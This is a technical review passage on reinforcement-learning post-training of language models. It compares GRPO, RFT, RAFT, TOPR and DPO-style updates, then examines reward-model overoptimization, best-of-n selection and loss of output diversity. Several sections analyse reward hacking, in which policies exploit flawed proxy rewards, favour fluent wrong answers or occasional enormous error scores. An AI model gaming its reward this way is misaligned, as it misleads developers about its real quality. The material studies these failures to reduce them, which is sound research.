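When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them and has no correct answer whose probability it can raise. GRPO gives these answers zero weight. Xiong and colleagues removed such prompts from Reinforce training on the Llama model, which greatly increased its training reward. Removing only the prompts with all-correct answers helped little. Once both kinds of prompt were removed, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also helped little. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds, did about as well as GRPO.

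They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding the all-wrong prompts. This would explain its lead over Reinforce, but not its small lead over RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers. It is also hard to reconcile with one of their own results. Subtracting the group mean in Reinforce also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, but it didn't raise the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point.

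#### A later lead for GRPO

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports the same crossover in a small model trained from scratch. The model must use fixed rewriting rules to reduce each string of symbols to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model must combine several steps into one. The reward checks the final symbol and the format, but not whether each step is valid.

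RFT and GRPO used the same prompts, with three seeds each, and RFT trained on fresh samples. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after GRPO training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. There was plenty of room to improve in this test, unlike in Chaudhry's test with 64 attempts.

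Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. Both methods found valid shortcuts, but RFT also produced many invalid ones. RFT trains on a whole answer if its final symbol is right, including any invalid steps along the way. GRPO compares right and wrong answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with n correct, its push on any feature of the answers is proportional to

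k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that contain the feature. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and that an invalid shortcut appears in 1 correct answer and 9 wrong ones. The result is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. RFT copies it from the one correct answer.

### Larger models and agent tasks

With larger models, top-only training did not always come close to GRPO, even on fresh samples. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to read two to five candidate programs and choose the one that passes every test. They compared GRPO and RAFT, which sampled from the current policy, with DPO, which used a fixed set of preference pairs. All three made the same number of gradient updates.

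GRPO led RAFT by about 12.6 points at every model size. Its lead over DPO shrank from 23.3 points on the smallest model to 6.7 on the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, where GRPO scored 80.5%. On that model, DPO scored about 6 points higher than RAFT, even though it trained on stale samples. DPO also cost less, at about $7 per training step compared with $13 for RAFT and $37 for GRPO. On the smallest model, RAFT scored 32.3%, barely above random guessing, and DPO scored below chance because it gave a readable choice only 43% of the time.

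These results suggest that learning from wrong answers matters at every model size, while fresh samples matter most for small models. But each method was run with only one seed, and GRPO had an advantage because its reward also penalized badly formatted answers. The task may also put RAFT at an unusual disadvantage, because a random guess is right about a third of the time, so many of the correct answers that RAFT imitates could contain poor reasoning.

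The gap was also smaller when the wrong programs were nearly correct. On those problems the 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell for the larger models, while GRPO's kept rising.

Data is harder to match on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. According to *CodeScout* (2026), many developers who use RFT in software engineering train a smaller model on successful attempts sampled from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning trains the smaller model on its own attempts instead, so a difference in results would not show which update is better.

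### How much weight wrong answers should get

Training a model on wrong answers can harm it when the samples come from an earlier version of it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, sampled solutions to GSM8K problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and made one training pass over them, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but accuracy then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers didn't state a result in the required form.

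A fixed dataset keeps wrong answers that have become unlikely, and Reinforce goes on pushing their probability towards zero with full force. The method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, TOPR, gives a wrong answer the weight

−min(π(y) / μ(y), 1)

where μ is the policy that generated the samples. A wrong answer that has become ten times less likely therefore counts one-tenth as much. Correct answers always keep a weight of 1, so the model can still learn from a correct answer that it currently finds unlikely.

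Training only on correct answers was stable but produced a much less accurate model than TOPR. TOPR's advantage came from also training on wrong answers, which left fewer problems that the model rarely or never solved.

Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance between the two kinds of answer by subtracting a constant c from every reward. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, their effective share is

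p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

For example, if half the answers are correct and c is 0.8, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one gets −1.8, so the effective share of correct answers is 10%. Accuracy peaked when this share was about 10–20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, and fell markedly when it exceeded 50%.

The share is calculated before TOPR reduces the weights on unlikely wrong answers, so wrong answers have less actual influence than their share, and that influence shrinks as training proceeds. The result therefore doesn't mean that wrong answers should have most of the influence in every method.

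The multi-round experiments also included a variant that sampled 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the dataset with random wrong answers. This variant reached 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for a uniform sample. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarcer.

#### When wrong answers dominate

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that too much weight on wrong answers can also destabilize GRPO. Training became less stable as they reused older samples, and it could collapse suddenly. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the answers in a group, but not across their tokens. The model writes longer answers to difficult problems, which it more often gets wrong, so wrong answers contribute more tokens and can dominate the update.

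The BAPO method adjusts GRPO's clipping limits at each update. It raises both limits step by step until tokens with positive advantages contribute at least 40% of the training signal or the limits reach a fixed maximum. Raising the upper limit includes more tokens from correct answers that have already become more likely. Raising the lower limit removes tokens from wrong answers that have already become less likely.

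Xi and colleagues tested the method on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Year | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2024 | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7B | 2025 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| 32B | 2024 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| 32B | 2025 | 78.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

Each year has only 30 problems, so BAPO's lead over GRPO is at most the equivalent of one problem. The stability results are stronger evidence, since BAPO beat GRPO at every level of staleness tested. BAPO still trains on wrong answers, so these experiments support limiting the influence of wrong answers rather than removing them. Its 40% target is compatible with TOPR's peak at 10–20%, because BAPO measures the balance after clipping, while TOPR's share is measured before the weights are reduced.

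### Why the studies disagree

The direct comparisons vary the age of the samples, the use of wrong answers, the choice of prompts and the number of passes over each answer, and most vary several of these at once.

| Top-only method | Source of samples | Training prompts | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, Chaudhry | Base model | 73 to 100 | 8.4 to 10.9 points |
| RFT in three rounds, Chaudhry | Latest model, each round | 73 | 7.7 points |
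| RAFT++, Xiong and colleagues | Current policy | About 860,000 | 0.2 to 0.8 points |
| RAFT, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Current policy | 50,000 | About 12.6 points |

#### Fresh or stale samples

In theory, fresh samples bring the two updates close together. Suppose that the policy solves a problem with probability p, and let s₊ and s₋ be the average gradients of its correct and wrong answers. The average gradient over all fresh samples is zero, so p·s₊ + (1 − p)·s₋ = 0. Training on correct answers alone then gives an average update of

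p·s₊ = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋)

This is also the average update for a full group weighted by reward minus the expected reward. So for a single prompt, including the wrong answers affects how noisy the update is but not its average direction. With stale samples, the gradients no longer average to zero, and the two updates can point in different directions.

This fits the small gap for RAFT++ and the larger one for RFT on a fixed set of samples. It doesn't explain why RAFT did so much worse in the code-selection task, where its samples were fresh. Testing the effect of freshness on the counting task would require running RFT with new samples at every step, which Chaudhry did not try.

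#### Wrong answers

Even when the average updates match, a top-only method can learn errors from a single group, such as the invalid shortcuts in the symbol-rewriting task. Training on the group's wrong answers as well can correct these errors. But the 7.7-point gap between GRPO and three-round RFT doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, because it also reflects GRPO's more frequent sampling, higher learning rate and additional rollouts. The PODS test that kept only the highest-reward answers doesn't isolate it either, because recomputing the advantages gave some of those answers negative weights.

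#### Choice of prompts

The methods also weight prompts differently. With fresh samples, top-only training weights each prompt by p(1 − p), as GRPO would if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. Because of that division, GRPO gives relatively more weight to hard problems than top-only training does.

GRPO also skips groups whose answers all have the same reward. On the mixed counting problems, the share of these groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% near the end. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) found that 47.7% of groups had equal rewards when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, 43% of GRPO's recorded updates had a zero gradient with a 4-billion-parameter model and 49% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

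If this filtering explained GRPO's lead, RFT should improve when it trains only on prompts with mixed results. Chaudhry predicted that it would, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on these prompts than on the full set. GRPO's accuracy differed by at most a point between the two sets. On this task, at least, filtering the prompts this way didn't make RFT competitive with GRPO.

#### Passes over the same answers

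RFT made several passes over the same answers to at most 100 counting problems. GRPO returned to each problem in the larger sets about 24 times, but generated new answers each time. Reused answers become increasingly stale as the policy changes, and the model has more chances to memorize them.

In Chaudhry's tuning runs on the mixed prompts, going from four passes to eight raised validation accuracy from 62% to 66% at the lowest learning rate but lowered it from 67% to 57% at the highest. These scores come from one seed and 100 problems, so they are only a rough guide. RFT's best settings differed between prompt sets, so its 3.7-point gain from using mixed instead of easy prompts may partly reflect the number of passes.

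## Does selecting extremes make overoptimization worse?

Training on the highest-reward samples relies on the scores most likely to be inflated by error. The harm depends heavily on how strong the selection is. Small groups limit the harm, and full-group training can also overoptimize if it runs long enough. Most of the research is on picking the best of n answers without training a model on them, so the comparison between the three updates rests partly on theory.

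### The original scaling laws

Measuring overoptimization with human ratings is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

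They optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n kept the answer with the highest proxy score and trained nothing. Reinforcement learning trained a policy with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

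Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies, and β is not the strength of a KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall back to their starting level. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve takes about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

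Best-of-n gained and lost gold reward at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. This may not mean that selecting extremes is riskier, because Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, which selects the single best answer, but its gold reward peaked higher. Best-of-n therefore did slightly worse by this measure, although only the reinforcement learning runs trained a policy.

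Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If gold reward and error were independent and normally distributed, part of every gain in proxy reward would be a gain in gold reward, and with equal variances that part would be half. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold reward weakens.

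### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

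σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain therefore stops growing once K exceeds a limit that depends on the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, the limit with 600 comparisons is K = 2.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, it is K = 8.7, or the best of about 16,000. This is an upper bound on the gain, so a real reward model may start to push the policy in the wrong direction at a smaller K.

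The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a line in √M explained 80.3%. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the data strongly support slow growth but don't settle its exact form.

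Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward. The result is the target distribution of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, with λ equal to one over the penalty coefficient. The quality of the reward data therefore limits both approaches similarly. But they reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they leave that test to future work.

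### A contest between right and wrong answers

A reward model can score correct answers higher on average and still give its highest scores to wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The outcome depends mostly on the average scores when n is small, but on the upper tails of the two score distributions when n is large.

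Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out, the two maxima meet at about

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose correct answers have a mean reward of 1 and wrong answers a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively. The exponent is then 2 and n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the exponent is 8 and n* is about 3,000. With this small reduction in spread, a group of a thousand is still safe, whereas before a group of eight was already too large.

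Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, not the exact best value of n. If half of all answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, numerical integration shows that accuracy peaks at about 65% when n is 5 or 6, then falls back to its starting value of 50% at about n = 64.

They then scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. For three pairings of dataset and answering model, they report the average scores and variances under six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. This pattern, which eventually favours wrong answers, therefore seems common.

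Selection still helped overall, because accuracy kept rising on many problems. The table shows accuracy on all problems and on the subset where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | Problems | n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | All | 32.60% | 36.05% | 37.31% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | Hacking subset | 15.76% | 15.07% | 3.66% |
| Skywork, 8B | All | 33.45% | 37.92% | 39.45% |
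| Skywork, 8B | Hacking subset | 15.71% | 15.26% | 4.87% |
| Allen AI, 8B | All | 31.50% | 33.70% | 34.32% |
| Allen AI, 8B | Hacking subset | 19.02% | 16.36% | 5.68% |

The subset contains only problems where selection eventually fails, so its decline shows how severe the failure can be but not how common it is. Most of the decline came after n = 1,024, far beyond the size of a normal training group. But four perfect rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, so repeated small selections could reach the harmful range if the reward model stayed the same.

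### What the contest implies for training

We can compare the three updates using the same Gaussian example, assuming that half of the initial answers are correct and that the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. This comparison is an argument from a simple model, not an experimental finding.

An answer that scores between 0.1 and 3.5 is then more likely to be right than wrong, but one that scores above 3.5 is more likely to be wrong. Only about 0.8% of answers score above 3.5, so a small group rarely contains one and a large group usually does.

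| Group size | Highest-scoring answer is correct | Lowest-scoring answer is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 39% | 21 points |
| 8 | 64% | 15% | 49 points |
| 64 | 50% | 1% | 49 points |
| 256 | 35% | Under 1% | 35 points |
| 1,024 | 21% | Under 1% | 21 points |

A top-only update trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer in each group. With groups of eight, 64% of these answers are correct, up from the initial 50%. With groups of 1,024, only 21% are correct, so training would make the model less accurate.

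A best-and-worst update still favours correct answers overall, even with groups of 1,024. Wrong answers score lowest in their group more often than highest, so the update pushes them down more often than up. But the wrong answers it pushes down may be incoherent, while those it pushes up may be fluent and contain a hidden error. The update could then replace obvious mistakes with persuasive ones, and counting right and wrong answers would not reveal this.

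A full-group update initially moves the model in the right direction, whatever the group size. The average reward is 0.5, so correct answers get an average weight of +0.5 and wrong answers get −0.5, apart from a small correction for group size. But about 37% of wrong answers score above the group average, and the update makes those more likely.

This advantage may not last. Under exponential tilting with strength λ, the average score is 1 + λ for correct answers and 2.25λ for wrong ones. The averages meet at λ = 0.8, when 60% of answers are correct. Beyond that point, the full-group update increases the share of wrong answers. At λ = 1.6, the share of correct answers has fallen back to 50%, at a KL divergence of only 2.1. Best-of-n doesn't fall back to 50% until n is about 64, where the KL divergence is 3.2.

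In this example, maximizing the raw reward does worse than choosing the best of n answers at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, while exponential tilting has no fixed limit and favours outliers more strongly. The full-group update is safer for a single step, but the policy it eventually produces may not be safer.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds, in an exact calculation with a few possible outputs, that both reweighting the whole distribution and best-of-n selection can overoptimize. The initial policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, reweighting raises true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at λ = 20, while best-of-n raises it to 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, both methods make the policy worse.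 These results don't show that selection is inherently more harmful, because the final values of 0.40 and 0.10 don't represent equal amounts of optimization.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Errors near the top of the ranking matter more than errors near the bottom because optimization moves most of the probability to the top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this for KL-penalized training. They measure true reward as a quantile between 0 and 1 and assume that the proxy only rearranges answers, so that its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If f maps the true reward to the proxy reward, the trained policy's average true reward is

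∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here β is the penalty coefficient and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy score u. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest proxy scores. At β = 0.1, the top 10% of proxy scores receive 63% of the weight and the bottom 10% receive less than 0.01%. The KL divergence is the same for every f, so any loss of true reward comes from misranking.

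Zhang and colleagues compare two kinds of error in a proxy reward. A "top wrong" proxy ranks the best answers in reverse order and everything else correctly. Its win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. A "worst wrong" proxy reverses the order of the worst answers. Even if it ranks only the top 10% correctly, its win rate quickly approaches the best possible curve at moderate divergence.

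How far the win rate falls depends on how many answers the proxy reverses. With very strong optimization, a policy trained on a "top wrong" proxy ends up producing the worst answers in the reversed group. These answers still beat 90% of the original policy's output if that group is the top 10%, but only 20% if it is the top 80%. A reward model that gives its highest score to a terrible answer could lower the win rate even further, but reversing the order of the best answers can't represent that error.

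Best-of-n has the same weakness, since the best of eight samples is in the top 10% of proxy scores 57% of the time. A best-and-worst update also depends on the bottom of the ranking, which Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. Reversing the order of the bottom 10% may do little harm, because the rejected answer would still be among the worst 10%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers improved the rubrics by asking another model what distinguished two strong answers. The table shows win rates against a stronger version of the model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

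| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing excellent answers helped more than comparing good ones, and using more pairs with greater variety also reduced overoptimization in longer runs. These updates used the full group, so training on every rollout still requires accurate scores for the highest-reward answers.

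### Heavy-tailed errors

Overoptimization is most severe when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may then give no protection.

The theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. With such rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original policy is arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by copying the original policy almost all the time and occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

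Suppose that the original policy gives answers with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that a new policy gives them with probability 10/t. At t = 1,000, the new policy gives such answers 1% of the time, which adds about 15 to the average reward, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, which also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003, so the KL penalty is almost zero. If the high scores come from errors, the average true reward barely changes.

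Kwa and colleagues also analyse a selection method closer to a top-only update, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward (true reward plus error) exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward of the selected answers back to that of the original policy. If the error has a light enough tail and true reward has no upper limit, the average instead rises without limit.

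#### How likely this is

The theorem shows that harmful policies with a high score and low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. This failure can't happen when the reward is bounded, as it is with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 sequences generated by a language model, the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that output the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original policy but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They could not search every possible sequence, so they can't rule out heavier tails.

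Overoptimization still happens with light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors Gao and colleagues measured were not independent of true reward. Features that raise the proxy score, such as excessive length, may also make the answer worse. In that case, the true reward can fall even without very large errors.

Top-only selection uses only the ranks of the rewards, so a single enormous score can't dominate the update, as it can in a full-group update that uses reward minus mean. But if that score is an error, the top-only update still trains the model to imitate the answer that received it. Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of an extreme score on a full-group update, because a single outlier in a group of eight can't have an advantage above 2.65.

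### Ranks, small groups and softened selection

Best-of-n limits how much selection can amplify an error. Suppose 1% of the original policy's answers contain a flaw that always earns the highest score. A flawed answer is then selected 7.7% of the time in groups of eight and 47% of the time in groups of 64. Using ranks doesn't prevent the error, but a small n keeps its influence modest, at least for a single round of selection.

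*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-n more formally. An earlier analysis, which judged methods by average true reward and reward models by squared error, concluded that best-of-n was suboptimal. Sriraman and Block argue that developers usually learn rewards from comparisons, so the numerical size of a reward may mean little. They judge a method by its win rate, and a reward model by how often it misranks two answers from the original policy.

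Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is optimal by these standards if n is well chosen. But they also find that it remains vulnerable to reward hacking when n is too large, and they propose a regularized version whose guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. Their results support using a moderate group size more than always choosing the most extreme answer available.

#### Choosing the best answer less often

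Another remedy is to make selection less strict. Soft best-of-n samples n answers and picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ). With λ = 0, it picks each answer with equal probability, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the earlier group of eight rewards, λ = 5 would pick the 0.9 answer 50% of the time and the 0.7 answer 18% of the time.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for a broad family of methods, including best-of-n, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, it has a single peak, which makes the best selection strength easier to find.

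For soft best-of-n, the best λ is the value at which proxy reward and true reward stop being correlated among the selected answers. Until then, favouring higher proxy scores still raises true reward on average. The same rule explains the Gaussian example, where the average proxy scores of correct and wrong answers are equal when the share of correct answers peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They made a proxy reward that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

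In a more realistic test, researchers trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, sometimes with 25% of the labels changed to imitate human disagreement. They applied these models to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When true reward rose and then fell, softening the selection or choosing a smaller n avoided the decline. When a small model always disagreed with the true reward, not selecting at all worked best.

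Their tuning method needs a sample of true rewards, which could come from a stronger reward model that takes more compute to run. Yano and colleagues' method needs no true rewards. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and stops sampling when the lower-scoring group appears likely to supply the selected response. In the hacking subset, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy at n = 8,192 from 4.87% to 8.55%, recovering only part of the loss. Aminian and colleagues also analyse soft selection with an imperfect reward, using KL divergence and the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

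These tests of softened selection all choose answers at inference time, so they don't show whether a trained model would keep the benefit. In training, softened selection would mean sampling the answer to imitate instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, or weighting several good answers. Either would spread the update across more of the group and reduce the influence of a single mistaken score.

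### Overoptimization in trained models

Selecting an answer at inference time leaves the policy unchanged, so a reward-model error affects only the answers selected. Training can spread the error to other prompts and make the flawed answers more common in later groups of samples. But a trained model may fall well short of the distribution that training targets, which would weaken the effect. Inference results alone are therefore not enough to predict how much a policy will overoptimize.

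#### DPO and related methods

DPO can overoptimize even though it uses no separate reward model during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC (which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss) at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

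For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-n curve, had a similar error. The fit therefore confirms the rise and fall without showing whether DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning or selection.

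Longer answers only partly explained the overoptimization. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimization. A model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was also a poor predictor of the quality of its own answers. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two for DPO and SLiC.

One explanation for overoptimization is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose the data contain one comparison preferring answer A to B and another preferring B to A, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy can therefore minimize the loss by giving each answer 50%, or by giving both almost nothing and moving nearly all its probability to answer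 C, which isn't in the data. In a small simulated task with only one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The main experiments used a fixed dataset of human comparisons, not the best and worst samples from the current policy. With fresh samples, the reward model would score some of the policy's unexpected answers, and training could then make those answers less likely. This would not help if the reward model scored them highly. The results show that a pairwise loss does not prevent overoptimization, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing extreme pairs.

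#### Training against a reward model

Reinforcement learning can overoptimize quickly even when developers keep updating the reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against a reward model that gave each answer a single score. Overoptimization began within 200 training steps in every round. Updating the reward model with new feedback corrected the problem, but the language model soon overoptimized against the new version too.

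Gao and colleagues had predicted that refreshing the reward model over k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold reward, if the constants in their reinforcement learning formula stayed the same and the policy covered an equal distance in each round. The newer experiment shows that refreshing the reward model is not enough to prevent overoptimization if each round lasts too long. This doesn't refute the prediction, because updates can raise the final reward without stopping overoptimization within each round.

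*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* also proposes measuring the correlation between proxy and expert rewards before training. Under a simplified model of reinforcement learning, training should raise the expert reward as long as this correlation is positive. This condition resembles the stopping rule for soft best-of-n. Measuring the correlation without much noise takes about a thousand samples.

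None of these experiments compares top-only, best-and-worst and full-group policies trained against the same flawed reward model. The DPO experiments by Xiao and colleagues come closest to testing extreme pairs. In those experiments, the harm came mainly from using the very worst answer as the rejected one. Choosing the highest-scoring of several hundred answers did little harm once the rejected answer was less extreme.

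## Does the policy lose variety?

A policy can lose variety even when every score is correct. Training that only raises the probability of correct answers usually makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but the model may solve fewer problems over many attempts. Also lowering the probability of wrong answers reduces this loss. Training only on wrong answers can preserve even more variety, but it fails badly with some models.

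### How one update moves the other answers

Treat the possible answers to a prompt as the options of a single softmax, each with its own logit. Training on a group changes the logit of answer i by

Δzᵢ = η (Wᵢ − C · πᵢ)

where η is the step size, Wᵢ is the total weight on samples of answer i, πᵢ is its probability, and C is the total weight on the whole group. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive this formula to study answers that are missing from the group. For these answers Wᵢ is zero, so only C matters. A top-only update has a positive C and lowers their logits, even if they are correct. Training only on wrong answers makes C negative and raises their logits. Best-and-worst and full-group weights sum to zero, so these logits stay the same.

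Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on a single sample and the result of conditioning exactly on correctness.

| Answer | Before | Raise A | Raise B | Lower C | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0 |
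| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Raising the probability of A takes probability from B as well as from C. Lowering the probability of C raises both correct answers. A's logit rises by 0.4 and B's by 0.2, in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. This slightly favours A, and the squeezing effect is a stronger form of the same bias.

If the group contains one A and one C, a best-and-worst update leaves B's logit unchanged. B's probability still falls, from 0.20 to 0.14, because A's logit rises.

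Averaged over the answers the model might sample, training only on correct answers leaves A and B at 0.47 and 0.23, while training only on wrong answers leaves them at 0.47 and 0.21. For small steps on fresh samples, the two average updates are identical. But a single correct answer can distort the ratio of A to B more than a single wrong one. Training on a correct answer moves the ratio to 4.5 or 0.6, while training on a wrong one moves it only to 2.4.

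### Why the ratios change

Exact conditioning on correctness keeps A twice as likely as B. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, of all distributions that produce only correct answers, this one is closest to the reference policy. But a right-or-wrong reward doesn't favour this distribution, because always answering A gets the same reward as mixing A and B.

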